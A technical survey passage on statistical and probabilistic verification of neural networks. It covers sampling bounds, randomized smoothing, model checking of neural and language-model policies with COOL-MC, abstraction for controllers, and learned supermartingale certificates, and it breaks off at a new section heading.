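The weights of a Bayesian neural network are random. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli et al., 2019) estimates the probability that a randomly drawn network has an adversarial example within a given region around an input.

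Each draw requires a complete verification to determine whether any input in the region changes the drawn network's output by more than a permitted amount. The result is yes or no, so the usual sample sizes apply. Cardelli and colleagues reduced these sample sizes with a sequential scheme based on Massart's bound, which improves on Hoeffding's when the probability is far from 1/2. They used the scheme to compare several ways of approximating the weight distribution, on networks that classify handwritten digits and traffic signs.

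Sampling suits this problem because there are too many weights to split their space into boxes, and a modest claim needs few samples. For example, if 59 randomly drawn networks are all adversarially robust at an image, then with 95% confidence a random network is robust there with probability at least 0.95, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. However, each sample requires a full run of a verifier, and a run that times out gives no result to count.

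An attacker may choose the worst input for each set of weights, so the input has no distribution and the probability is over the weights alone. The weights follow the distribution that the training method produced, which usually only approximates the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

### Sampling inside bound propagation

Marzari and colleagues use samples to tighten the bounds computed by linear bound propagation, which needs a range for the input of every ReLU. Sound ranges become very wide in deep networks. Their method instead evaluates the network on random inputs from the region and uses the lowest and highest values observed at each ReLU. These ranges are narrower, so they tighten the bounds just as smaller boxes do in branch and bound.

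A result by Samuel Wilks gives the number of samples needed, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. If more than 0.1% of the region gave values above the observed maximum, the probability that all n samples missed that part would be below 0.999ⁿ, which is less than 1% for n = 4,603.

In their experiments, the method certified, with at least 99% confidence, perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as those PROVEN certified. It also gave answers on instances from the annual competition for network verifiers that the sound tools had failed to solve.

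Adversarial robustness concerns every input in the region, but Wilks's result allows a small fraction of exceptions. For a unit that adds up 784 independent perturbations, a few thousand samples will rarely produce a sum beyond 65ε, though an attacker can reach 784ε. Marzari and colleagues therefore also use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to bound how far the true extreme lies beyond the observed one. Their confidence level depends on how well that extrapolation works, and in this example it would have to extend from about 65ε to 784ε.

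### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* also evaluates a network on noisy copies of an image, but its guarantee covers every perturbation within a radius. Cohen and colleagues developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The guarantee applies to a new classifier built from the original network. For an image x, the new classifier returns the class that the original network gives most often when normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to x.

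Let p be the probability that the network gives this class on a noisy copy of x, and suppose an attacker moves x by a distance r. Distance here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The noisy copies of the old and new images overlap heavily, which limits how far p can fall. The largest fall occurs if the network's decision changes across a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. In that case, the probability after the move is

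Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For any other network with the same p, it is at least as high. The class keeps its majority as long as this value exceeds 1/2, so no attack can change the decision within the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.9, the radius is at least 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. An attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over 784 pixels can alter each by only about 0.023. The formula depends on the network only through p, so it applies to any architecture.

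p ≥ 0.9 establishes only weak probabilistic robustness for the original network, which may still be easy to attack. The smoothed classifier is protected because it takes a vote over the noisy copies.

The program can't compute p exactly, so the certificate still depends on sampling. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a typical set-up with 2,000 network evaluations per image, 50 to find the winning class and 1,950 to compute a lower confidence bound on p. Even if all 1,950 copies get the same label, the 3/n rule gives a bound on p of about 0.9985 at 95% confidence, which limits the radius to 1.48 for σ = 0.5. A hundred times as many samples would raise that limit only to 2.08.

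Brau and colleagues consider this computation a major obstacle to using the method. Zargarbashi and colleagues tried their fast check alone and also tried following it with the full procedure on only the images it rejects. The combination certified 72% of ImageNet images with an average of 829 evaluations per image, while smoothing alone certified 70% with 2,000. The combination has only the fast check's weaker guarantee.

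### A confidence level and a guaranteed bound

Branch and bound took an hour to place the violation rate of ACAS Xu network 4,3 between 1.12% and 1.75%. About 6,000 random inputs would give a 95% confidence interval of similar width almost immediately. If the program has no errors, the range from branch and bound certainly contains the true rate. The sampling procedure would produce an interval containing the true rate at least 95% of the time, but any particular interval may miss it.

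The 95% confidence level means that the test passes a network that exceeds the permitted failure rate at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a network that passes meets its requirement. If a developer tests 100 networks that all exceed the permitted rate, about five may pass, and every one that passes is unsafe. Younes and Simmons mistakenly state the guarantee of Wald's test as a limit on the probability that a property is true, given that the test rejected it. The test limits only the probability of rejecting the property, given that it is true.

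The risk of an unlucky sample is nevertheless the easiest of these problems to reduce. Lowering the permitted error probability from 5% to one in a million raises the number of runs about fourfold, from 18,445 to about 72,500. A developer who retests after each round of training can therefore divide that error probability among the tests while adding relatively few runs to each.

Samples do not prove anything about the inputs between them, however high the confidence level. When branch and bound proves a box safe, even an attacker cannot find a failure in it. If the noise distribution changes, the algorithm only has to recompute the probability of the box. A million safe samples from the same box could still miss an unsafe region with up to three millionths of the box's probability, and under a different distribution most inputs could fall in that region.

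## Neural controllers in random environments

A network that steers a vehicle acts repeatedly, and chance affects the outcome of each action. The natural model is an MDP with the network as its policy. A trained network resolves every choice of action, which reduces the MDP to a Markov chain, so the algorithms for Markov chains apply unchanged. The difficulty is constructing that chain from a network with thousands of weights.

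### Building the chain by running the network

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a program of that name that connects trained networks to the model checker Storm. The user describes the environment as an MDP in PRISM's modelling language and states a PCTL property. COOL-MC then builds the induced chain:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Run the network on a state that is still unprocessed and read off the action it chooses.
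3. Add the MDP's transitions for that action, along with any new states they lead to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unprocessed state is left, then pass the chain to Storm.

The program evaluates the network once per reachable state and uses only its output, so the method works for any architecture, while bound propagation has to compute bounds through every layer.

Leaving out unreachable states can make the model much smaller. In a model of a taxi that must carry passengers without running out of fuel, the MDP has 8,576 states and the induced chain has 252. In a model where an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid, nearly all of the million states are still reachable, but the number of transitions falls from 119 million to 29 million because each state keeps only one action. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, Storm could check this chain but ran out of memory on the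 full MDP. On a 12-by-12 grid, the chain was also too large. Building the chain for the 10-by-10 grid took 52 minutes, and checking it took 4.

The method needs a finite model whose reachable part fits in memory. The policy must also depend only on the current state, because the program runs the network only once per state. The network's choice may be random, as long as its probabilities are known. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) deals with such networks. Each transition probability is then an average over the actions, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each action.

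The model must also match the environment the network will act in. Networks usually learn in a simulator, and COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between that simulator and the MDP. If the user's description of the MDP contains an error, the result is exact but applies to the wrong environment. States need labels before a property can refer to them. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses COOL-MC to label several hundred numbered patient states automatically from the clinical observations for each number.

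COOL-MC can also leave some choices of action open. Suppose the taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. COOL-MC then allows, at each of these levels, every action that the network would take at any of them. The result is again an MDP, for which Storm computes a best and a worst case.

### Language models as policies

Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, is small enough to measure how far a policy falls short of the best one. The lake is a four-by-four grid of cells numbered 0 to 15. The agent starts in cell 0 and must reach cell 15 without falling into the holes in cells 5, 7, 11 and 12. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other with equal probability. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is.

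The agent can get from cell 0 to cell 9 without any risk by walking into walls. If it chooses "left" in cells 0 and 4 and "up" in cell 8, its slips eventually carry it to cell 9, and none of them leads into a hole. It can return to cell 9 from cells 2 and 8 just as safely, so those cells have the same value as cell 9. From there, the best choices are "down" in 9, "left" in 10 and 6, "right" in 13 and "down" in 14, which gives

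x₉ = (x₁₃ + x₉ + x₁₀)/3

x₁₀ = (x₉ + x₆ + x₁₄)/3

x₆ = (0 + x₉ + x₁₀)/3

x₁₃ = (x₁₄ + x₉ + x₁₃)/3

x₁₄ = (1 + x₁₃ + x₁₄)/3

The solution gives x₉ = 14/17 ≈ 0.824, which is the probability that the agent reaches the goal from the start. Storm computes a maximum of 0.822 over all policies, for a model that rounds 1/3 to 0.33. The network that Gross and colleagues trained in 2022 falls into the water with probability 0.18, so it is practically optimal.

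Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, replace the network with a language model. For each reachable state, the program writes a prompt that describes the task and the state and asks for the name of one action. A parser reads the action from the reply, or uses a default action if it finds none. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same reply, so the prompt, the language model and the parser together form a memoryless policy. The verification result applies only to that combination, so a reworded prompt would need a new check.

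The study tested five small models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. The table gives the probabilities of failure, with the trained networks for comparison:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
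| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On the lake, Mistral appears to beat even the optimal policy because it avoids the holes without ever reaching the goal. Its induced chain has only four states, and the only way to avoid the holes within four states is to choose "up" every time, which makes the agent slide back and forth along the top row forever. A trader can avoid bankruptcy just as easily by never buying anything and keeping the starting capital. A policy can therefore score well on a safety property alone by doing nothing, so the until operator or a second property is needed to require progress.

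Running the language model takes most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the lake, while Llama took 13 seconds.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, compares policies with the best achievable probability and uses much stronger language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The language model reads the MDP's description and the property, then writes out all the weights of a separate small policy network, with no training. COOL-MC builds the Markov chain induced by that network. If the property fails, the language model edits the weights using the computed probability and some sample decisions.

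The tasks were to reach the goal on the lake, complete two taxi jobs, and turn a capital of 5 into 50 on the stock market. The best achievable probabilities of success are 0.822, 1 and 1, respectively. Each language model tried each task three times, and all 18 networks came within 0.0001 of the optimum on the first attempt. Gross notes that the models of these environments are public, so the language models may have seen them or related policies in training.

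The study also shows how little a network's accuracy reveals about its induced chain. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome. The opposite happened under a stricter requirement, that the taxi complete both jobs and never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel before that:

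P≥1 [¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2]

One network met this requirement while choosing optimally in 37.9% of the states. The language model then corrected the network's mistakes using a list of optimal actions, which raised that share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. A single wrong action is enough to cause this drop if every run passes through the state where it occurs. One round of feedback from the model checker repaired the network.

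COOL-MC does not check states outside the chain. When Gross tested the six networks for two jobs on a third job, four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The chain for two jobs ends with the second delivery, so COOL-MC had never run the networks on the states that follow. Even two networks with the same chain can work differently inside. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), Gross, Betten and Spieker trained several networks to imitate one optimal policy and found some that had identical chains but relied on different inputs. Combining such networks could be more robust than using one of them when the environment changed.

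### Continuous states and several possible actions

A pole balanced on a cart has infinitely many positions, so COOL-MC cannot run the network on each of them. If each step has finitely many outcomes, the chain from a single starting position is still finite over a limited number of steps. But a useful guarantee has to cover a whole region of starting positions.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the positions into boxes. Their environment is deterministic, and the randomness comes from faults in the controller's hardware. For example, a command may fail with probability 0.1, or the hardware may carry it out twice. Their method, MOSAIC, follows a box of starting positions step by step. Bounds on the network's outputs can show that one action has the highest output throughout a box. If they don't, MOSAIC splits the box until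 each part has a single action.

The original box then becomes an abstract state with one choice for each part. Suppose the network pushes left in one half of a box and right in the other. The abstract state offers both pushes, and each has its own probabilities for success and failure. As in the section on abstraction, these choices come only from merging. For every position s in a box ŝ,

Pr_s(failure within k steps) ≤ Pmax_ŝ(failure within k steps).

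Model checking the abstract MDP gives a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure, and every starting box whose bound is below the permitted failure probability is safe. Bacci and Parker evaluated the method on a cart-pole system and a pendulum.

Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, treat aircraft collision avoidance in a similar way. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.) The decision logic of the ACAS X family of systems is a very large table of numbers. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explains that certified aircraft hardware has limited storage and that networks can compress the table. That earlier work calculated which encounters could occur when the aircraft's motion stays within given bounds.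 Under such an analysis, a single extremely unlikely collision makes the whole system count as unsafe, so the 2021 method computes probabilities.

It divides the entire input space into cells, and a network verifier finds the actions that the network might choose in each cell. The upper bound for a cell is based on the worst of these actions and, for each random outcome of that action, the worst cell that the aircraft could then be in. Any cell that overlaps the unsafe region gets the value 1.

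The paper illustrates this with a slippery surface around a pit, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1. Suppose that moving up from a cell can end in either of two cells with bounds 0.1 and 0.3, and that the other three outcomes lead to cells with bounds 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The bound for "up" is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.245.

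If the network might also move right, an action with a bound of 0.15, the cell's bound is still 0.245, even if the network moves up in only a tiny corner of the cell.

Smaller cells reduce both errors, but a uniformly fine grid has too many cells when there are several inputs. The algorithm therefore starts with one large cell and splits only cells with more than one possible action, down to a minimum size. Because the verifier is slow, the algorithm first runs the network on each cell's corners. If two corners lead to different actions, the cell needs splitting, so the algorithm skips the verifier call. It also splits safety-critical cells further while solving the MDP. Katz and colleagues obtained meaningful bounds for networks loosely based on ACAS X.

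### When the network itself acts at random

Some networks output a probability for each action, which can help when several goals compete or when an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. Each position in a box may then have its own probabilities, so an abstract state covering the box would need infinitely many choices to list them. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) instead use an interval MDP, with a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action.

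The network computes a score zⱼ for each action, and the softmax function e^zⱼ / Σ e^zᵢ converts the scores into probabilities. A mixed-integer linear program, which represents each ReLU's two cases with a 0–1 variable, gives the minimum and maximum of each score over the box. Combining an action's maximum score with the minimum scores of the others gives an upper bound on its probability, and the reverse gives a lower bound. For example, if there are two actions, with scores between 1 and 2 for the first and between 0 and 1 for the second, the first has a probability of at most e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and at least e/(e + e) = 0.5.

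The algorithm splits a box until no action's probability varies within it by more than a chosen amount. It samples 1,000 points to decide where to cut. The shape of the regions can greatly affect the bound. In one experiment, the network hits a bouncing ball with a paddle, and failure means that the ball stops bouncing within 20 steps. With rectangles, the upper bound on the failure probability was 0.63. With octagons, which can also have diagonal sides, it was 0, so the controller is safe over that period and the first bound, though valid, was far above the real risk. Both runs took about half an hour.

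In a second test, a network accelerates or brakes a car that is following another. The bound on the probability of a collision within 7 steps ranged from 0.62 to 0.031, depending on the settings, and the tightest bound took two and a half hours to compute. For an inverted pendulum, the bound over 6 steps was 0.057. These were typically the most steps that Bacci and Parker could check in three hours, on networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The environments were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the networks.

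### Predicate abstraction with a neural policy

A discrete model can also be too large for COOL-MC. To handle such models, Vinzent and colleagues add a neural policy to probabilistic CEGAR, a refinement method that uses spurious counterexamples to decide how to split the states. Their state variables are integers with limited ranges. When the environment can carry out the network's chosen action in several ways, an adversary picks one. The controller is safe if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p, from every permitted starting state and against every adversary.

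The loop works as follows:

1. Start with a single predicate, which separates unsafe states from all others.
2. Build the abstract model. An abstract transition exists only if some real state in the block allows it and the network chooses that action there. A solver decides this, with one extra constraint for every ReLU in the network.
3. Compute the highest probability of reaching an unsafe block. If it is at most p, the controller is safe.
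4. Otherwise, collect the abstract paths to unsafe blocks, from most to least probable, and test whether they are real.
5. If real paths from a common starting state have a total probability above p, the controller is unsafe. If not, add predicates and return to step 2.

A path can fail the test in step 4 because the environment does not allow it, as in ordinary predicate abstraction, or because of the network. For example, a block may contain states in which the network would load a second package onto a truck, but in the states that the truck can arrive in, the network makes it drive off instead. The new predicate then has to separate the two groups of states, so it approximates a piece of the network's decision boundary.

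As in the original method, the paths must also be possible from the same starting state. The algorithm tests this for the environment alone before including the network, because checks that include the network take the most computation.

Both verdicts are always correct, and the loop ends because the model is finite, so the method is sound and complete in principle. A second version raises and lowers p in steps of 0.05 and returns lower and upper bounds on the failure probability.

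Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 32 combinations of a network and a task. The tasks include random failures: blocks may fall onto a table with limited space, puzzle tiles may slide into forbidden positions, and a truck may drop packages when it carries more than one. Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, the method brought the bounds to within 0.05 of each other on 16 of the 32. Ten of these controllers fail with a probability of at least 0.95 in the worst case. The other six have worst-case failure probabilities between 0.17 and 0.41, so the experiments contain no controller with a proven failure probability below 0.17. The running time grew quickly with the size of the network. For three networks that stack four blocks, it was 18 seconds with 16 units in each hidden layer, 33 seconds with 32, and about two hours with 64.

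For comparison, they encoded each network as part of the model and ran five existing probabilistic model checkers on it, including PRISM and Storm. Some of these tools have no real-valued variables, so the encoding rounded the network's values and might not always have reproduced its decisions. Storm finished one instance in 180 seconds, compared with less than 80 seconds for the new method. All other runs of the existing tools ran out of time or memory. The comparison did not include COOL-MC, which runs the network outside the model. This avoids the encoding but still requires storing every reachable state.

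### Sampling the induced chain

Simulation does not need to store the states. In 2020 Timo Gros and colleagues introduced *deep statistical model checking*, in which a trained network makes the choices in an MDP and a statistical model checker simulates the resulting chain. They applied it to the Racetrack benchmark, in which a vehicle moves on a grid and its acceleration commands sometimes fail. On tracks small enough for ordinary model checking, they could compare the network with the optimal policy.

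The result is only probably correct, but the network can be any size and can have memory, since a simulation can keep track of the history.

Sampling can be slower than model checking. In the 10-by-10 obstacle model, the expected time until a collision is 471 steps, so the 18,445 runs needed for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 8.7 million network evaluations. COOL-MC used one million evaluations, one for each state, and computed an exact answer. Sampling would still work on the 12-by-12 grid.

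Sampling is also more limited than abstraction because it estimates the probability from one starting state, or from a random one, and cannot find the worst starting state in a large region. It also has trouble with runs that never end. Simulating Mistral's policy on the frozen lake would show an agent wandering along the top row until someone stopped the program, while a graph search on the policy's four-state chain immediately proves that the goal is unreachable.

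### Networks that perceive

In many systems the network does not choose the actions. It classifies what the sensors record, and a conventional controller acts on the result. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, bring such a network into a Markov chain without analysing its weights. Their method, DeepDECS, runs the classifier on a labelled test set and counts its errors. The probability that it outputs class j when the true class is k is

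p(j | k) = (test inputs of class k that the network classifies as j) / (test inputs of class k).

The user supplies a chain in which the controller can observe the true class. DeepDECS adds the network's output to each state as a separate variable. When the environment moves to a state of class k, the chain draws the output from p(· | k), and the controller can then use only that output. The true class stays in the state because it determines whether a collision happens.

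The method can also use ordinary network verification. While the system runs, it checks whether each input passes tests such as adversarial robustness around that input or a minimum confidence. DeepDECS measures separate error rates for inputs that pass and inputs that fail, so the controller can act more cautiously on a doubtful classification. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another test never makes the best controller worse.

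They tried this on a simulated robot that travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving object. A network predicts whether a collision is coming, and the controller sets the probability that the robot waits. The robot had to complete its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.75, and in as little time as possible. PRISM evaluated every combination of waiting probabilities in steps of 0.1. The controllers that used both tests came closest to those with perfect perception. A second study was about designing alerts for inattentive drivers, using a network that estimates attentiveness from car and body sensors.

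### Are successive errors independent?

In the DeepDECS chain, each output depends only on the true class at that moment. Given the true classes, an error at one step therefore doesn't change the probability of an error at the next. This is doubtful for a camera, because glare or an unusual object that causes one error is usually still there in the next picture.

Suppose a classifier misses an obstacle in 10% of pictures, and a robot collides only if it misses the obstacle three times in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of a collision is 0.1³ = 0.001. If a miss is followed by another miss with probability r, it is 0.1 × r²:

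| Probability r that a miss repeats | Probability of three misses |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

The error rate on single pictures is 10% in every row, so a test set of unrelated pictures cannot show which row applies. The discrepancy grows with more pictures. The probability of getting all ten pictures wrong is one in ten billion if errors are independent, but still 0.1 if they always repeat.

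Assuming independence can also make a system look worse than it is. If a false alarm has probability 0.1 at each of ten steps, independent errors disturb 65% of journeys, but errors that persist for a whole journey disturb only 10%. The computed probability can therefore be higher or lower than the true one.

Calinescu and colleagues compared their predictions with simulated journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints, and the differences shrank as the journeys got longer. This is good evidence that the chain describes the simulator. But the test set came from the same simulator, and the robot can meet a new object at each waypoint, so errors probably seldom persist from one waypoint to the next. In the driver study, the same person sits in the car for 45 minutes, and if the sensors misread that person once, they may well do so again.

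A Markov chain can represent persistent errors if its states also record whether the last output was wrong. The transition probabilities have to come from recordings of consecutive pictures. If those recordings only show that r lies between 0.1 and 0.9, an interval MDP puts the probability of three misses between 0.001 and 0.081.

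## Proving a probability bound with a learned certificate

Consider a random walk on the integers that starts at 0 and at each step moves up by 1 with probability 0.4 or down by 1 with probability 0.6. We want to bound the probability that it ever reaches 10. The walk has no lowest state, so a model checker can't list all its states. Merging all states below some point into one block gives a finite abstraction, but its upper bound is 1 wherever the block begins, because an abstract policy can restart from the block's top state any number of times.

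### Supermartingale certificates

The alternative is a single formula that covers every state. Suppose a function V assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state s.
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every bad state.
- From every other state s, the average of V over the next state is at most V(s).

Then the probability of ever reaching a bad state from s is at most V(s).

To prove this, we stop each run when it first enters a bad state. No step raises the average of V, so after n steps the average is at most V(s). The average is also at least the probability that a run has reached a bad state by then, because V is at least 1 on runs that have reached one and at least 0 on all others. This probability is therefore at most V(s) for every n, and so is its limit, the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

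A *supermartingale* is a random process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value, and V is a *supermartingale certificate*. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Kushner's 1965 work on control systems. Optimistic value iteration uses the same principle to check the upper bounds it guesses for finite models.

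For the walk, take V(x) = 1.5^(x − 10). It is never negative, and it equals 1 at x = 10. The average after one step from x is

0.4 × 1.5^(x − 9) + 0.6 × 1.5^(x − 11) = (0.6 + 0.4) × 1.5^(x − 10) = V(x).

All three conditions hold, so the walk reaches 10 from 0 with probability at most 1.5⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.0173. This bound has no time limit, and proving it took one line of algebra even though the walk has infinitely many states.

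This bound is exact, but a valid certificate can also give a loose bound. With 1.2 in place of 1.5, V falls on average and the bound is 0.16. With 2, the bound would be 0.001, which is below the true probability, but V fails the third condition because it rises by 10% on average at each step. The first condition is also necessary. The function x − 9 equals 1 at x = 10 and falls on average, but it would bound the probability when starting from 0 by −9.

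### Training a network and checking the result

Older methods fix the form of V in advance, often as a linear function, and solve for its coefficients. This is fast, but a program may have no linear certificate, and the user may have to describe the reachable states by hand. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, use a small ReLU network as V instead. Its output is a sum of ReLUs, so it can't be negative. Their method repeats three steps:

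1. A learner trains the network on sampled states. The loss penalises bad states where V is below 1 and other states where V rises on average. A third term pushes V down at the starting states, to make the bound tighter.
2. A constraint solver called Z3 searches all states, not just the samples, for one that breaks a condition.
3. If the solver finds such a state, it joins the samples and training resumes. If the solver proves that none exists, the largest value of V over the starting states is a valid bound.

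Suppose the walk stops permanently if it falls to −5. A learner that has sampled only the states from 0 to 10 might produce V(x) = ReLU(x + 1)/11, which meets every condition on those samples and would give a bound of 0.09. But the solver can return the counterexample x = −1, where V is 0 and its average after one step is 0.036. A later candidate, ReLU(x + 5)/15, is valid and proves a bound of 1/3. Adding a second ReLU lets the function bend at 0, and (ReLU(x + 5) + 0.5 ReLU(x))/20 lowers the bound to 1/4. The true probability is 0.015, and a bound close to it requires a function with more bends.

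The bound's validity depends on the solver and the formulas it receives, not on how the network was trained. One version of the learner estimates the average of V over the possible next states by simulating a few of them, and both versions train with a smooth substitute for the ReLU. These approximations can produce a bad candidate, but the solver checks the actual ReLU network, using an exact formula for the average derived from the program's code.

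A counterexample here is a single state. It shows that the candidate certificate fails, but the system may still be safe. If the loop runs out of time, the user learns nothing about the true probability.

Some systems, including the original walk with no stop at −5, have a simple certificate that no ReLU network can express. At low enough states, the graph of any ReLU network is a straight line, and only a flat line can stay nonnegative without rising on average as the walk drifts down. Once V is flat, the third condition prevents it from rising at any higher state before 10. V would then have to be at least 1 at 0, so it would give no useful bound on the probability.

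### How tight the bounds are

Abate and colleagues tested their method on 17 small programs. Some of the programs run on hardware that occasionally fails, and others move a robot that must avoid a hazard. They compared the bounds with those from the best linear certificates. The results below use the better of their two versions, which differ in how the learner computes the average of V:

- Four programs had no linear certificate. The networks gave bounds between 0.04 and 0.10.
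- On six programs the networks were clearly better. For a robot driving beside a cliff, the bound fell from 0.455 to 0.055.
- On seven simple programs, where the network was a single ReLU, the linear certificates were slightly better. The largest relative difference was 0.0166 against 0.0121.

The linear method took less than half a second per program, while training and checking a network took between 6 seconds and about 4 minutes. The networks had at most two hidden layers. A second layer helped on a program whose fault rate differs between two regions, because a single layer of summed ReLUs can only represent convex functions.

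A bound that improves on the linear one may still be far above the true probability. In one benchmark, a robot starts at position 10 and moves back by 2 or forward by 1 with equal probability. It stops below 0, and the hazard lies beyond 100. The linear bound is 0.099 and the network's is 0.027. But 1.6^(x − 100) is also a valid certificate, since ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 1.6⁻² ≈ 0.995 < 1, and it proves that the probability is below 10⁻¹⁸. The network had only three ReLUs, so it had too few bends to follow such a steep curve.

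### Systems steered by neural controllers

When a neural network chooses the system's actions, the certificate is a second network. The abstraction methods described earlier for controllers with continuous states could often check only a few steps ahead, but a certificate covers unlimited time.

In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues began with a requirement that the system reach a target region with probability 1. Their certificate V is nonnegative and falls on average by at least some ε > 0 at each step outside the target. Since V can't fall below 0, the expected time to reach the target from state s is at most V(s)/ε. For the walk, V(x) = x + 5 falls by 0.2 per step on average, so the walk takes at most 25 steps on average to get from 0 to −5. Lechner and colleagues used this method to prove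 stability for neural controllers on two reinforcement learning tasks.

Many tasks also have states to avoid. For these, *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) combines the two kinds of certificate. For a required probability p, V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states. Outside the target, V must also fall by at least ε on average wherever it is at most 1/(1 − p). Multiplying V by 1 − p gives a certificate of the earlier kind, so the probability that V ever reaches the unsafe level is at most 1 − p. On the remaining runs, the average decrease in V ensures that the system reaches the target with probability 1.

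Constraint solvers don't scale to large networks, and these have hundreds of units, so the verifier checks a grid of states instead. At each grid point it requires V to fall by an extra margin τK, where τ is the grid's spacing and K limits how fast the quantities in the condition can change between points. If every grid point passes, V falls by the required amount at every state in between. V's average over the noise also needs a guaranteed bound, and a sample average gives only a statistical one. The verifier therefore divides the noise values into cells, bounds V on each by bound propagation, and adds up the bounds weighted by the cells' probabilities.

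Žikelić and colleagues verified probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding obstacles. Their training loop usually adjusts the controller along with the certificate, so the verified controller may differ from the one the user supplied. When they started with barely trained controllers, verification failed on all three tasks if the controllers stayed fixed, but succeeded on two if the loop could also change them.

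Higher probabilities make the grid much finer. For p = 99.9999%, V has to climb from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so K is enormous. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to climb from 0 to 13.8. They also compute tighter limits on how fast the networks can change:

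| Task | State variables | Highest probability verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s |

In a preliminary test with four state variables, the method verified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs.

### Dimension and known dynamics

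As with the boxes in branch and bound, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Refining the grid only where a check fails, as Badings and colleagues do, delays this growth but doesn't remove it.

Other work tries to make the search or the check easier. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) builds the conditions into training, because checking them afterwards limits the size of system that existing methods can handle. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can produce a certificate as a by-product. If a policy satisfies a specification with probability 1, a constant minus the policy's expected future reward is a certificate, given a suitable reward and some further conditions. Abate, Contro and colleagues tested this only on finite models.

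All these certificates also assume that the system's dynamics and noise distribution are known. In the walk, the certificate 1.5^(x − 10) remains valid if the probability of moving up is lower than 0.4, even if it varies from state to state. But if that probability is 0.41, the walk reaches 10 with probability 0.026, which is above the certified bound.

Giacobbe and colleagues propose watching for such errors while the system runs. Their monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets at each step that V will rise by more than the certificate allows. If the certificate is valid, the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Raising an alarm at 20 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%.

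On the walk, the simplest strategy of this kind multiplies the wealth by 1.5 after each step up and by 2/3 after each step down, so the alarm sounds once the walk has taken eight more steps up than down. If the true probability of moving up is 0.6, this takes about 40 steps on average. If that probability is 0.41, even the best fixed stake needs more than 14,000 steps, and the walk may reach 10 long before that.

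## Language models as Markov chains

A certificate is only as reliable as the transition probabilities it is based on. A language model computes the transition probabilities of its Markov chain, so they are known, but the chain has too many states to list.

### The text so far as the state

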